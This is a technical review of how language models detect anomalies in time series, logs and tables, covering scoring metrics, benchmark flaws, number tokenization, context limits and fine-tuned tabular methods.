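# Language models as anomaly detectors for numbers, logs and time series

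## What counts as an anomaly and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection is the search for readings, rows, log entries or stretches of time that do not fit the data's expected pattern. An anomaly may be a temperature that no healthy pump produces, a card payment unlike the holder's others, or a log line that a server writes only when a disk is failing. Factories run detectors on production lines, banks on transactions, and data-centre operators on telemetry (the measurements and records that machines and programs send out about their own state). Work on the problem goes back to the 1950s. The usual tools are statistical methods and, more recently, purpose-built neural networks, both of which compute directly on the numbers.

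A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a small unit of text. This training isn't designed for sensor readings, but one can write a column of numbers as text, or draw it as a plot, and ask the model what looks wrong. In *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this without any training on the data, and they knew of no earlier attempt. Most learned detectors must be fitted to each new signal, whereas a model that needed no fitting could be used immediately. Judging whether this works requires a definition of an anomaly and a way to score the answers, and scoring in this field has had serious problems before.

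### Definitions and kinds

For a time series, meaning readings x₁, x₂, … taken at regular intervals, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, give two definitions. One assumes that some rule G produces each reading from the n readings before it. A reading is then anomalous if it lies further than a tolerance δ from what the rule predicts:

|xₜ − G(xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₙ)| > δ

The other allows for chance. The recent past makes some next values likely and others unlikely, and a reading is anomalous if its probability, given that past, falls below a small threshold ε:

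P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₙ) < ε

If the noise around the prediction is bell-shaped and always equally wide, the two definitions flag the same readings. Otherwise, they can give different results. For example, if a valve rests at either 0 or 10 with equal odds, the best single prediction is 5. A reading of 5 therefore has no error under the first definition, but the second flags it because the valve never rests there. In practice, G and P are unknown, so every detector tries to estimate one of them from data that may already contain anomalies. This is tolerable only because anomalies are assumed to be rare.

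Some anomalies are visible without any regard to order. An out-of-range anomaly lies far outside the values the series normally takes, and one could shuffle the readings and still find it. A contextual anomaly is wrong only for its place in the sequence, and shuffling destroys the evidence. Zhou and Yu divide these further:

- A contextual point anomaly is a single reading inside the normal range that does not fit its neighbours.
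- A trend anomaly is a change in the rate of change, as when a tank that fills by one centimetre a minute starts filling by three, or starts draining.
- A frequency anomaly is a change of rhythm, as when a compressor that cycles every sixty seconds begins to cycle every forty. Analysts usually look for it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies.

A model that finds out-of-range anomalies but misses contextual ones is probably not using the order of the readings.

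A short series shows the difference:

20, 30, 20, 30, 20, 30, 30, 30, 20, 30

The values alternate, so the seventh should be 20, but it is 30. A range rule that accepts anything from 20 to 30 misses this error. A rule that compares each value with the one two steps earlier catches it, since the fifth value was 20. But that rule also wrongly flags the ninth value, a normal 20, because the value two steps earlier is the faulty 30. This happens to any detector that predicts from recent readings without removing the ones it has flagged, because it then judges later values against the anomaly.

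### The detectors that language models have to beat

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors by what they measure: the distance from a stretch of data to its nearest neighbours, how isolated it is from the rest of the data, or prediction error. The baselines that recur in language-model studies fit this scheme.

The simplest predictor is a moving average, which takes the mean of the last few readings as the expected value and flags readings far from it. It does badly on the series above. A two-reading average stays at 25 up to the seventh value, which is 5 away like every value before it. Only the ninth value stands out, because it is 10 below an average of two 30s. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the standard statistical forecaster. It removes drift where necessary by working with differences between successive readings. It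 then predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecasting errors, with weights fitted to the series. A fit that put all its weight on the value two steps back would behave like the two-step rule and raise the same false flag.

The matrix profile finds anomalies without forecasting. It cuts the series into overlapping windows, finds the most similar window elsewhere for each one, and records the distance between them. The window with the largest distance is the most anomalous. With windows of three readings and plain Euclidean distance, every window in the example that contains the seventh value is at distance 10 from its nearest match, and every other window has an exact match. The method therefore locates the anomaly correctly and does not flag the ninth value on its own.

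An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random cut-off values until each item sits alone. Odd items need fewer splits, so a short path through the tree means a high anomaly score. The method can find a contextual anomaly when applied to windows of readings, but not when applied to single readings, because the seventh value is then just one of six 30s.

Neural detectors mostly measure prediction error. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, a neural network for sequences) learns to predict the next reading from earlier ones, and the gap between prediction and reading is the score. An autoencoder compresses a window of data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on normal data, it reconstructs anomalous windows less accurately than normal ones. Alnegheimish and colleagues describe the common pipeline as four steps: learn the pattern, generate the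 series the model predicts, measure how it differs from the real series, and extract anomalies from those differences.

All of these detectors produce a score for each reading, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A common choice is the mean score plus three standard deviations.

### Precision, recall and the always-alarm baseline

Once a detector has raised alarms, we can count its hits (true positives, TP), false alarms (false positives, FP) and misses (false negatives, FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of anomalies caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either one is low. The two-step rule in the example has one hit, one false alarm and no misses, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

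Whether 0.67 is good depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose a share p of the readings is anomalous and a detector sounds the alarm at every reading. It misses nothing, so its recall is 1. Its alarms are right exactly as often as anomalies occur, so its precision is p. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The always-alarm baseline is the F1 score of a detector that alarms on every reading. If a share p of the readings are anomalous, the baseline is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.01. In the ten-value example, p is 0.1 and the baseline is 0.18, so the two-step rule does show skill. Random guessing cannot beat the baseline on average, because a detector that alarms on a random share q of readings has precision p and recall q, and its F1 score, 2pq/(p + q), is largest when q is 1.

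An F1 of 0.6 is thus worse than a stuck alarm bell on a test set that is half anomalies, and thirty times better than one where anomalies are one reading in a hundred. Studies that build balanced test sets and studies that use raw telemetry produce F1 scores that no one can compare without knowing p. (Precision also falls when a detector moves from a balanced test to live data, where anomalies are much rarer.)

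### Scores that need no threshold

F1 depends on the threshold as well as on the detector. To separate the two, researchers sweep the threshold across all its values. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), where TN is the number of normal readings correctly left unflagged. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal reading, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Because normal readings far outnumber anomalies, a detector can raise many more false alarms than hits and still have a tiny false positive rate and a high AUROC. *The Elephant in the Room*, a 2024 benchmark paper by Liu and Paparrizos, shows a series where a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.97 but misses two anomalies.

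The area under the precision-recall curve does not have this weakness, since precision falls with every false alarm however many normal readings there are. For a random score, the area is close to p. But it is still calculated from each reading separately. An alarm two steps before the labelled start of a fault counts as a false alarm, and the start of the fault counts as a miss, even though an engineer would welcome the warning and the labeller may have put the boundary in the wrong place.

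VUS-PR, the volume under the precision-recall surface, adds tolerance at the edges of labelled anomalies. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the computation in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. Each labelled anomaly has a buffer of b readings before and after it. An alarm in the buffer, at distance d from the anomaly's boundary, receives credit of √(1 − d/2b), which is full credit at the boundary, 0.87 halfway out and 0.71 at the outer edge. There is no penalty for raising no alarm in the buffer. Recall is then multiplied by the share of anomalies detected at least in part, so detecting all of one long anomaly does not make up for missing five short ones. Precision and recall at every threshold form a curve, and the curves for every buffer length from 0 to a maximum L form a surface. The score is the volume under this surface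 divided by the number of buffer lengths.

Sylligardos and colleagues found that random anomaly scores average a VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 readings, because wider buffers make a random guess more likely to count as correct. VUS-PR values are therefore comparable only when the maximum buffer is the same. In one of their examples, a detector whose output stays flat except near three real anomalies scores 0.608, while another whose output fluctuates over the whole series and raises a clear false alarm scores 0.689. Their remedy, AutoVUS, chooses the buffer separately for each anomaly by its gain over chance. It gives the two detectors 0.605 and 0.261, and lowers the random average at 128 readings to 0.04.

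### Why older results mislead

For years, most papers tested detectors on a few public datasets: web traffic from Yahoo, mixed series from the company Numenta, spacecraft telemetry from NASA, and server metrics known as OMNI or SMD. Wu and Keogh (2020) examined these datasets in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* and concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

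Their most striking complaint was that many of the problems were trivial, meaning that one line of basic code could solve them. Each line they tried flagged a reading when the jump from the previous one exceeded a moving average of recent jumps, plus a multiple of their spread, plus a constant. Such lines solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%), and for 193 series a single constant was enough. However, Wu and Keogh searched for the constants separately for each series, using the labels, a limitation they partly concede. The result therefore shows that a simple threshold separates the anomalies from the rest, but not that a simple detector would have found that threshold without the labels. They reply that deep-learning detectors often have ten or more settings of their own, and that a data set solvable with one line of code is a poor place to show the value of several thousand lines.

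Wrong or missing labels also make scores misleading. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserve the label equally, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only those unlabeled events would have scored zero. The anomaly attributed to the city marathon came from the clocks changing on the same day. In another series, the signal freezes three times but only one freeze is labeled.

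The density and position of the anomalies also caused problems. In some NASA test series, a single continuous anomaly covers more than half the data, which puts the always-alarm baseline above 0.67. Many Yahoo anomalies come near the end of the series, perhaps because recording stopped when the system broke, so a program that always flags the last reading has an excellent chance of being right. Wu and Keogh advised the field to abandon all four collections, but in 2024 Alnegheimish and colleagues still tested language models on data that included SMAP, a set of NASA satellite telemetry.

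Scoring by point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, made matters worse. Under this method, one alarm anywhere inside a labelled stretch counts as detecting every reading in it. The reasoning was that an operator needs only one timely alert. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the adjustment raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, with no change in the detector's output.

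Random guessing gains the most from this adjustment. Suppose 5% of readings are anomalous, in stretches of 300, and a detector flags a random 1% of readings. Its F1 before adjustment is 0.017. The chance that it flags at least one reading in a given stretch is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, so adjustment raises its recall to 0.95. The number of false alarms stays the same, so precision rises to 0.83 and F1 to 0.89. Real stretches can be longer. In SWaT, a data set from a water-treatment plant, they average nearly 1,900 readings. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores could match state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks after adjustment. It also found that, without the adjustment, an untrained network did about as well as the published methods, which casts doubt on the methods as well as the metric.

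Several replacements followed. One, PA%K, adjusts a stretch only if the detector has caught more than K% of it. Another, affiliation F1, gives credit according to how close in time the alarms lie to the anomaly. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, fed random detectors to twelve measures on the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, which Wu and Keogh had built as a cleaner test with one anomaly in each series. In a single run no replacement was badly fooled: a random detector came within 10% of the best real one on 11% of series at most. Picking the best of several random runs changed that. With 41 attempts to choose from, chance matched real detectors on 98% of series under affiliation F1 and on about 60% under AUROC, but on only 8% under VUS-PR. (On the Numenta series even VUS-PR gave way a quarter of the time.)

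Zhou and Yu score their language models with the affiliation measure, which they call "affinity F1". In Lyu's test, a single random score had a median affiliation F1 of 0.68, so a score of 0.7 is very little evidence that a model can detect anomalies, unless the same study reports how guessing does on the same data.

### TSB-AD and the benchmarks after it

TSB-AD, Liu and Paparrizos's benchmark, addresses both the data and the scoring. It holds 1,070 series from 40 data sets, of which 870 are univariate (one measured quantity) and 200 are multivariate (several measured together). Four people inspected the series for the known flaws, and detectors helped check the labels. Liu and Paparrizos pruned the old collections despite the advice to abandon them, keeping 259 of Yahoo's 367 series, and argued that easy anomalies are worth keeping as long as sophisticated methods still fail on them. They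 objected that the UCR archive marks only the most prominent anomaly in each series, which leaves others unlabelled because real series usually contain more than one. TSB-AD tunes settings on one set of series, scores detectors on another, and uses VUS-PR as its main measure.

Their results for univariate data show how much the choice of measure matters. In the table, Sub-PCA is a statistical method that flags windows far from the few directions along which most windows vary. Spectral residual detects what is unusual in a signal's frequencies. TimesFM and Chronos are time-series foundation models, pretrained on many numerical series instead of text. OFA is GPT-2, a 2019 language model, partly retrained on time series.

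| Detector | VUS-PR | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Matrix profile | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| LSTM prediction error | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Spectral residual | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| TimesFM | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Chronos | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OFA (GPT-2) | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Sub-PCA has the best VUS-PR of the 32 univariate detectors tested, but only six of the others have a lower point-adjusted F1. On VUS-PR, foundation models had overtaken classical detectors only on series with isolated anomalous points, where TimesFM ranked first. Point-adjusted F1 alone would suggest that they had overtaken them in general.

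Scores vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Sub-PCA scores 0.93 on traces from a computing cluster but 0.03 on simulated engine-disk data, where a clustering method reaches 0.89. A pretrained model may also score higher on data it saw during training. MOMENT, another time-series foundation model, averaged 0.38 across the univariate series without fine-tuning, but 0.12 on the subset its developers had held out of its training. Language models train on much of the public web, so they may also have seen benchmarks that have been online for years.

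Some of the univariate series in TSB-AD are single channels taken from multivariate data, and the collection includes a channel only if at least one existing detector scored well on it. This rule is a sensible guard against meaningless labels, but it also biases the collection towards anomalies that existing methods can find. A new detector with different strengths might therefore get less credit than it deserves.

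Later work has largely adopted the benchmark, but papers use it differently. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) trains each detector on an anomaly-free opening section of every series and evaluates on 350 univariate and 180 multivariate series, while *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same lists without labelled training data. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), which tests models that read plots, uses only eight of the 23 univariate data sets. It reports that these contain 64 series, 30 of them from Yahoo, and that the share of anomalous readings ranges from 0.6% to 9.4%. The always-alarm baseline therefore varies from about 0.01 to 0.17 within one test.

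*TAB* (2025) is a second large comparison, covering 44 detection methods. Neither it nor TSB-AD records why an anomaly happened, so they cannot be used to check the reasons that language models usually give with their answers. Stanzione and colleagues built SHAD to check those reasons. They ran real storage clusters for eighteen hours at a time, cut off disks, servers and software processes on a schedule, and recorded 171 metrics every minute. Each of the 215 series has labels for the metrics that belong to the failed component and a written account of the failure, so a grader can check the explanation as well as the alarm.

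## Turning numbers into text

A language model takes tokens as input, so readings have to be written out as text before it can look for anomalies in them. This step, called serialization, loses information at several points, and a detector needs some of that information.

### From readings to a string

Alnegheimish and colleagues first subtract the smallest value in the series from every reading. This leaves no negative values, which saves a token for each minus sign, and preserves the gaps between readings. It also removes the absolute level from the model's input, so a freezer that varies between −20 and −18 degrees and an oven that varies between 200 and 202 can produce the same string. The program keeps the minimum and can restore the level afterwards.

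Next they round each reading to a fixed number of decimals and drop the decimal point, which would otherwise cost another token per reading. With three decimals:

0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002, 0.462 → "244,309,2,462"

The example shows only the rounding; subtracting the minimum first would give "242,307,0,460". Rounding changes a reading by up to half a unit in the last place kept, here 0.0005, and smaller changes in the signal can disappear. Readings from a working sensor with noise of 0.0002 may become a run of identical numbers, like those from a dead sensor.

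They decided against scaling every series to the range from 0 to 1, because rounding would then merge more values. If a single spike reaches a thousand times the normal range, rounding to three decimals turns every normal reading into 0.000 or 0.001 and erases any subtler anomaly. Their string also has no timestamps, so if the recorder stops for an hour, the readings on either side of the gap appear next to each other.

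The last step before tokenizing was to cut the series into overlapping windows, because GPT-3.5 accepted only 16,000 tokens and Mistral 7B only 32,000. For direct prompting, in which the model names the anomalies, the windows held up to 500 readings for NASA telemetry and 200 for the other data, and each reading appeared in about five windows. Forecasting used windows of 140 readings, each starting one reading after the previous one, so the model processed most readings about 140 times.

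### How tokenizers split numbers

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and tokenizers differ in how they handle numbers. *TokSuite* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Some split every number into single digits, some allow groups of digits (sometimes capped at three), and others give numbers no special treatment, so one token may mix digits with letters. GPT-3.5 split 234595678 into 234, 595 and 678, while Mistral gave each digit its own token.

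Alnegheimish and colleagues put spaces between digits so that GPT-3.5 would process each one separately, as in "2 4 4 , 3 0 9 , 2 , 4 6 2". The spaces improved GPT-3.5's results but worsened Mistral's. Mistral already processed digits separately, so the spaces only made the string longer and probably less like the numbers in its training text. The evidence is thin because the comparison they show covers only one advertising series, but it agrees with earlier forecasting experiments.

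Groups of digits cause trouble because tokenizers usually form them from the left. *IGC* (2025) points out that, in Llama 3.1, working out a digit's place value therefore requires knowing the length of the whole number. The reading 1234 becomes "123" and "4", while 12345 becomes "123" and "45", so both begin with the same token even though the second is about ten times as large. Grouping from the right would give "1" and "234", and "12" and "345", which separates the thousands from the rest. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) scores tokenizers on how closely their splits match right-aligned groups, and finds that measures of digit handling correlate with task accuracy in models trained for the comparison.

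When each digit is a separate token, a small increase in a number can add a token even though a much larger increase may not. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models, but not in Llama 3. Going from 100 to 900 doesn't change the number of tokens.

*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, among more recent models, Qwen uses single digits, while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama versions have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes groups of up to three digits in GPT-4o and, from reverse engineering, in Claude. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, also inferred groups of three for Claude from Anthropic's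 token-counting service, with separate tokens for the spaces around a number. If so, spacing out the digits of "244" as "2 4 4" now increases the count from one token to five.

Advice about spacing can also go out of date within one model family. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) prescribes spaces between digits for GPT and DeepSeek models but not for Qwen or Llama. This suits early Llama models but not Llama 3, which groups digits.

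It is hard to say how much the way numbers are split into tokens still matters. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave consistently better arithmetic. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) measured 100% accuracy on simple addition for two Llama 3 models, which group digits, and 98.5% for Gemma 2, which does not. It also found that models process digits separately internally, even when one token holds several. Sums this easy cannot reveal a small disadvantage, and neither paper tests anomaly detection, so anyone building a detector would have to try both formats on their model.

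Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can do the arithmetic in text, but some calculations take thousands of tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted the tokens that GPT-5 generated at its highest reasoning setting. Finding a minimum or maximum took 585 tokens on average, and computing one standard deviation took 19,709. A detector that sets its threshold at three standard deviations has to compute the standard deviation, and has to recompute it for every window if the threshold moves.

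### Fitting the data into the prompt

The storage-cluster recordings of Stanzione and colleagues contain 171 metrics, each read once a minute. At 1,021 readings per metric, that is 174,591 values. Writing each value as four digits and a comma takes five tokens with a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, or roughly 870,000 tokens for the whole recording. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes needs three tokens per value, or about 520,000 in total. Putting spaces between the digits raises the total to at least 1.4 million if each space is a token.

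If a prompt can hold B tokens, and there are M metrics at c tokens per value, the longest window that covers every metric is

w = B / (c × M)

At five tokens per value, GPT-3.5's 16,000-token context window holds 18 minutes of the cluster's data, and Mistral's 32,000-token window holds 37 minutes. A million tokens, which several current models accept, hold 19.5 hours, enough for the 17-hour recording but not for two days of data.

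Short windows hide slow drifts. Suppose a temperature rises by 0.005 degrees per reading and normally fluctuates by two degrees either way. It climbs 40 degrees over 8,000 readings, which is obvious on a plot, but only one degree within a window of 200 readings. That is less than the noise, so every window looks normal. Alnegheimish and colleagues reported a related failure, in which their forecasts did not follow the trend of a signal, and concluded that capturing the trend would take a window longer than 140 readings.

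Sending each metric in its own prompt allows longer windows, but the model cannot compare metrics. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the monitoring company Datadog in which the average lifetime of security certificates on one cluster looks normal by itself and is anomalous only when compared with the other clusters. Putting all the metrics in one prompt makes such comparisons possible, but related readings end up far apart. Listing the storage cluster's metrics one after another puts same-minute readings of neighbouring metrics about 5,100 tokens apart, while listing the readings minute by minute puts successive readings of one metric 855 tokens apart.

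Liu, Luo and colleagues faced this trade-off with simulated spacecraft telemetry. For direct prompting, they used windows of 500 readings (250 seconds) with a single series and 10 readings (five seconds) with several. The simulated faults lasted 500 seconds, so nearly every window during a fault contained no normal behaviour for comparison. On the multivariate tasks, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 judged between 48% and 51% of windows correctly, which is chance level. Liu and colleagues blame weak reasoning about how variables relate and a lack of aerospace knowledge, but the short windows could also explain much of the result. Short windows can be enough for a detector trained on normal telemetry. GCAD, a purpose-built detector with such training, reached an average F1 above 0.9 on the same tasks with windows of 30 readings, whereas the language models had only the prompt. Longer prompts might not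 have helped them, since Liu and colleagues had tried various window sizes and kept the ones that worked best.

Real telemetry can be larger still. The series in *ARFBench* average about 38,000 values, and the widest has 2,283 metrics. When a series was too long to give to GPT-5 or Qwen3 32B as text, Xie and colleagues removed 25% to 70% of it from the middle, along with any anomaly there. GPT-5 answered 56% of questions correctly from text and 63% from plots. The plots didn't need these cuts, so the cuts may explain part of the difference.

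### What comes back

Even when the input fits, the model's answer has to identify the right readings. Alnegheimish and colleagues first asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for the positions of the anomalies, but GPT-3.5 often gave positions beyond the end of the series, and Mistral gave values instead. They therefore asked both models for values, and a program marked every reading in the window that had one of those values.

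This workaround cannot pinpoint a contextual anomaly. In the series 20, 30, 20, 30, 20, 30, 30, 30, 20, 30, only the seventh reading is wrong. If the model correctly answers "30", all six readings of 30 are flagged, for a precision of 0.17. Printing an index beside each reading avoids the problem but uses more tokens.

Instead of a usable answer, some replies contained generic Python code, a question about which detection method to use, or a comment on the length of the series. To keep the output to numbers, Alnegheimish and colleagues lowered the probability of all other tokens.

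GPT-3.5 also returned a "repetitive prompt" error when every value in a window was the same. This affected 36 of the 80 NASA signals, and up to 85% of the windows. The study counted those windows as free of anomalies, but a constant reading can itself be the fault. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe how a spacecraft's star sensor that freezes at one value can lead the control software to fire the thrusters continuously.

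Newer models avoid some of these failures. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) sent strings of identical items to 205 models and got numerical answers, so models no longer usually reject such input outright. Output format still depends on the model. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 returned only an integer, as instructed, in 159 of 160 replies, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting until it hit the token limit in 400 of 460. Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they answer. Xie and colleagues set a limit of 2,000 tokens and marked the resulting blank replies as wrong, though a limit of 10,000 gave similar scores.

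### Long runs of numbers

The out-of-range positions suggest that models count poorly, and longer context windows have barely helped. Dai and Fan asked each model how many identical items a string contained, and recorded the length up to which it gave the exact count more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash about 350 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96. Across release years, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on increased token use by a median factor of 224 and left the median result unchanged.

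Identical items are an extreme case because a reasoning model cannot write notes that refer back to a particular item. Ordinary readings differ, so the model can use their values to keep track of its place. The result applies most directly to a frozen sensor or a long stretch of zeros, where a model may notice the fault but misstate when it began. Counting can still be hard when the items vary. Six open-weight models that had to count one kind of item among others and answer immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well when all the items were the same.

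Language models find it harder to locate an item than to count items, even in short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least 4 billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly, but models struggled to locate the last few items. *SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sequences of up to 512 numbers. On average, the models correctly located the largest integer 75% of the time and the last 1 in a string of zeros and ones 39% of the time.

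Sun and colleagues attribute the decline with length to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a new one. The weights must sum to 1. Suppose the relevant token has a raw score 5 higher than each of n − 1 similar tokens. Its weight is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

which is 0.60 for 100 tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.015 for 10,000. A real model has many attention heads and can learn larger score gaps, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why a long list of similar numbers is harder than prose of the same length.

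One remedy is to replace the separator after every sixteenth number with a line break, which adds no tokens. This raised accuracy from 75% to 92% on finding the largest integer and from 39% to 87% on finding the last 1. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered average accuracy slightly. Line breaks reduced accuracy for the smallest model tested, which has 0.6 billion parameters, but helped models with 4 billion or more.

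Having the model write code to do the calculation helped more, raising average accuracy from 53% to 79%, or to 84% when combined with line breaks. Sun and colleagues caution that the model must still copy the numbers into the code correctly, and in their test it copied sequences of more than 256 decimal numbers without error only 14% of the time. Dai and Fan also found copying errors after a few hundred items in the two newer models they checked. Copying is a problem only when the data arrives in the prompt. A model that can run code on the original file doesn't have to copy the readings, and neither the tokenizer nor the context window limits how many of them the code can process.

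## Outliers in tables of numbers

The rows of many tables, which may describe patients, card payments or cell samples, have no time order. An anomaly in such a table is a row in a region of low density, where few other rows have similar values. These tables are therefore the simplest test of whether a language model can find outliers in numbers.

### Naming the odd values in a batch

In *Anomaly Detection of Tabular Data Using LLMs*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave models a batch of unlabelled values and asked for the positions of the abnormal ones. They listed each value with its position and told the model that abnormal data differ from the majority. They gave it no clean examples or threshold, and it could answer that every value was normal.

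One of their synthetic batches has 21 values. Sorted, they are:

−80.43, −57.44, −52.49, 4.37, 46.53, 47.49, 48.01, 48.04, 48.10, 49.18, 49.32, 50.28, 51.35, 51.36, 51.40, 51.51, 52.74, 53.00, 54.04, 54.15, 55.29

The first four values are the anomalies, but the usual rule of three standard deviations flags none of them. The outliers lower the mean to 32.2 and raise the standard deviation to 40.6, so all values from −90 to 154 pass. A limit of two standard deviations catches the three negative values but misses 4.37. Counting neighbours works better, because each of the four anomalies has at most one other value within five units, while every normal value has at least eight.

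For a table with several columns, Li and colleagues ask the model about each column separately. A row's anomaly score is the number of columns in which the model flagged it. This method misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, a height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each unremarkable, but they are unusual in the same patient. Li and colleagues also tried giving the model whole rows, but the results were worse.

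Their test data came from ODDS, a library of public outlier-detection tables that are almost entirely numerical. To fit the models' context windows, they sampled 150 rows from each table and kept the first ten columns. They compared the models with two classical detectors. ECOD works out how far each value lies in the tail of its column's distribution and combines the results for each row. The k-nearest-neighbours method (KNN) scores a row by its distance to its kth closest neighbour.

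| Detector | Mean AUROC on ODDS |
|---|---|
| ECOD | 0.755 |
| GPT-4 | 0.741 |
| KNN | 0.707 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.691 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.683 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.624 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.600 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.511 |

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 was thus about as good as ECOD, which is surprising for a model with no training for the task. But both treat each column separately, so they can miss rows in which only the combination of values is unusual. On a table of spoken vowels, GPT-4 scored 0.659 and ECOD 0.626, while KNN, which compares whole rows, scored 0.961. The pattern was the same on the musk table, where GPT-4 scored 0.633, ECOD 0.608 and KNN 0.949. KNN has a lower average partly because it did very badly on a few tables, such as mulcross, where it scored 0.111.

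The small samples also make individual scores unreliable. Fewer than 1% of the rows in the forest-cover table are anomalies, so a random sample of 150 contains one or two. On the speech table, GPT-4's score of 0.449 had a spread of 0.343 over three runs.

The weaker models made plain factual errors. Llama 2 matched positions with the wrong values, gave positions beyond the end of the batch, or listed every value as abnormal. On one short batch, even its 70-billion-parameter version missed two of the four outliers and flagged a normal value.

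To correct this, Li and colleagues generated 5,000 synthetic batches with known answers, half of them continuous numbers and half discrete categories. In the continuous batches, normal values came from a bell curve and anomalies from one ten times as wide, with at most a fifth of the values anomalous on average. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral to answer without intermediate reasoning because they doubted that the models could calculate a standard deviation reliably. Training raised the average AUROC by 0.089 for Llama 2 and 0.067 for Mistral.

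The fine-tuned Mistral could detect anomalies other than extreme values. Li and colleagues tested it on batches whose normal values clustered around −25 and 25, with a few anomalies spread from −100 to 100. The model flagged values between the clusters as well as outside them, although its continuous training batches had contained only one normal cluster. A rule based on distance from the mean would miss the values between the clusters.

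### Scoring a row by its probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and a detector can use these probabilities without asking the model a question. *AnoLLM* (Tsai, Teng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a small model on normal rows written as text, such as "transaction value is 0.2, user id is 1". A new row gets a high anomaly score if the model assigns it a low probability. AnoLLM standardizes numbers and rounds them to one decimal, which worked better than using raw numbers.

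If w₁, w₂, … are the tokens of the row and r is the number of column orders tried, the score is

score(x) = −(1/r) × Σⱼ Σₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over the row's tokens in the jth column order, and the outer sum runs over the column orders. Each token's probability depends on the columns before it, so the score can detect unusual combinations of values.

For example, a table might have a job column and a salary column, with 2% of people earning a very high salary. If 1% of people do a dangerous offshore job and half of them earn that much, a highly paid offshore worker scores −log 0.01 − log 0.5 = 5.3, using natural logarithms. If another 5% are cleaners and one in 10,000 cleaners earns that much, a highly paid cleaner scores −log 0.05 − log 0.0001 = 12.2. Scoring the columns separately would reverse the ranking, giving the offshore worker 8.5 and the cleaner 6.9, because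 the offshore job is rarer.

In theory, the order of the columns makes no difference. If salary comes first, the probability of a high salary is 0.02 and the probability of the offshore job given that salary is 0.25, so the total is again 5.3. But a real model's estimates are imperfect. If it estimates the second probability as 0.05 instead of 0.25, the salary-first score rises to 6.9 while the job-first score stays at 5.3. Averaging the scores over different column orders reduces the effect of such errors.

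Tsai and colleagues average over 21 random column orders and shuffle the columns throughout training. The shuffling seems to matter far more than the averaging. On ODDS, using many orders instead of one improved AUROC by only about 0.8%. On five tables of mixed data, keeping the original column order in both training and testing cut the average AUROC from 0.809 to 0.646. One likely reason is that shuffling turns a small table into many training texts and makes the model learn each column from many combinations of the others.

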